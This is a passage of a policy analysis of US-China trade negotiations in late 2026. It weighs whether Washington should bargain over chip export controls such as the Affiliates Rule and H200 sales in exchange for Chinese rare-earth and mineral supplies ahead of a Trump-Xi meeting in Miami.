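Such a purchase could be worth about $16 billion, which is what the H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong would cost. That is nearly as much as the farm goods China is supposed to buy in a year. Trump could present the sale as a success for American exports. Opponents of the sales would point out that the chips would raise China's computing power by about a fifth, and that Washington had asked for the purchase.

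A halt to new restrictions would probably be more useful to Beijing. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in an article republished by China Money Network that China "needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls". She thought officials in Beijing blamed the latest controls on divisions inside the Trump administration, which would give them a reason to work through Trump himself. But Bessent, whose department helped write the remote-access rule, was beside Trump in Shenzhen, so China can't easily negotiate with one faction and avoid the other.

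Washington could soften that rule without changing what it sells to China. BIS can still revise it, for example by raising the threshold above which foreign data centres need a licence. It could also approve licences generously under the present text, which people outside the government might not notice. Selling Blackwell chips to China would be a much bigger offer, but Trump has ruled that out for now, and a bill in Congress could take the decision away from him.

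China's best offers are probably minerals and rare earths, because American manufacturers can't quickly replace them. Ganglani recalls that Chinese licensing of rare earths in 2025 threatened to stop factories in the United States and Europe. Farm purchases and aircraft orders earn the United States money but don't protect it from another supply cut-off.

### Whether to bargain over security controls at all

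In principle, a government should not trade away an export control that it needs for its security. But American security also depends on Chinese minerals, and it would still depend on them if Washington refused to negotiate. If a gallium shortage would hurt American chipmaking and defence more than the Affiliates Rule helps them, suspending the rule to keep gallium supplies coming makes the country safer.

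A short suspension is also easy to undo, because the Affiliates Rule will return on 10 January if BIS does nothing. BIS has therefore conceded at most the sales made before then.

The usual objection to bargaining over export controls is that a government that gets something in return for lifting a control has a reason to impose more, partly to trade them away later. Washington and Beijing have both behaved in ways that fit this. China's minerals ban and rare-earth licences gave Beijing something to suspend in 2025, and BIS's Affiliates Rule, only weeks old when the truce shelved it, did the same for Washington. This doesn't show that either government wrote its rules for that purpose, but both have now seen that controls can be traded for concessions.

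Chips are a further difficulty because an H200 keeps working after a truce ends. China could accept a few hundred thousand of them in the spring and restore its minerals ban in the autumn. American companies can also stockpile minerals while the ban is suspended, so both sides face some risk, but a stock of gallium gets used up, while a data centre can train models for years. Rented computing power poses a similar problem, because Washington can cut off the rental later but the Chinese company keeps the model it has trained.

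A deal could also weaken controls that the United States runs with other countries. The MATCH Act, for example, would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking machines. Dutch and Japanese officials would have good reason to ask why their companies should lose business if Washington relaxed its own rules in return for soybean purchases.

On balance, the case for bargaining is fairly good for controls like the Affiliates Rule, which Washington can suspend for a few months and then restore. It is much weaker for advanced chips, unless the government has already decided that selling them is safe. In that case it isn't giving up any security, and it might as well ask for something in return.

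### The countermeasures that MOFCOM threatened

On 17 November China's Ministry of Commerce threatened to retaliate if Washington insisted on its new rule about remote access. A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban, although it could have hurt American manufacturers by letting the suspension expire.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy attached to MOFCOM, told Global Times that the extension showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". The extension was at least a sign that Beijing didn't want to break the truce over the rule, but it is much weaker evidence of progress on chips. China had agreed in September to extend the 2025 arrangements, so on 24 November it was probably keeping that promise, regardless of what Xi and Trump had said to each other in Shenzhen.

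Beijing has retaliated during the truce before. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) reports that on 5 August Beijing tightened export controls on drones and their key components, opened a national security review of imported printers and copiers, and put six American organisations on its countermeasure list. Beijing was responding to American restrictions on Chinese companies. Seven weeks later Xi was in Washington extending the truce. Evidently, Beijing can punish American companies without disturbing the minerals arrangement or causing Washington to end the talks.

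No similar package in response to the remote-access rule had been reported by early December. Beijing may have decided to drop the matter, but it also has good reasons to wait. MOFCOM made its threat conditional on what Washington does next, and BIS may still change the rule. Much of the damage to Chinese companies is also still to come, because the data centres that already serve them have until February to get a licence. Retaliating now would also spoil the preparations for the presidents' next meeting.

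### The meeting in Miami and the January deadline

Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of the year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. According to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, final decisions on the tariff cuts and the truce appear to be left to that meeting. Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view", which doesn't suggest he expects a grand settlement.

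Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told Ganglani before Shenzhen that the leaders might negotiate right up to the January deadline. He thought the main question was what conditions each side would set for extending the truce. He also said that attention had moved from tariffs to American export controls on semiconductors and Chinese ones on rare earths. If he is right, chips will matter in Miami even if no one there proposes a chip sale.

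Beijing has some reason to settle soon. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new Congress to be more confrontational when it meets in January. He expects Democrats to push the administration to enforce or restore strict controls on high-end AI chips. Lawmakers are also close to a deal on banning Chinese cars, according to China Money Network. Trump could promise Xi in December that his administration will hold back new restrictions, but he cannot make that promise for Congress.

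Another short extension looks more likely than a comprehensive deal. The two governments agreed to one in September despite disagreeing about farm purchases, rare earths and technology. Ryan Hass, a former White House adviser on China, said in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) that the Chinese want to "prolong this fragile stability for as long as they can". An extension would keep the minerals trade going and the Affiliates Rule suspended, and neither president would have to mention the H200. BIS could continue licensing the chip even as Beijing keeps it out.
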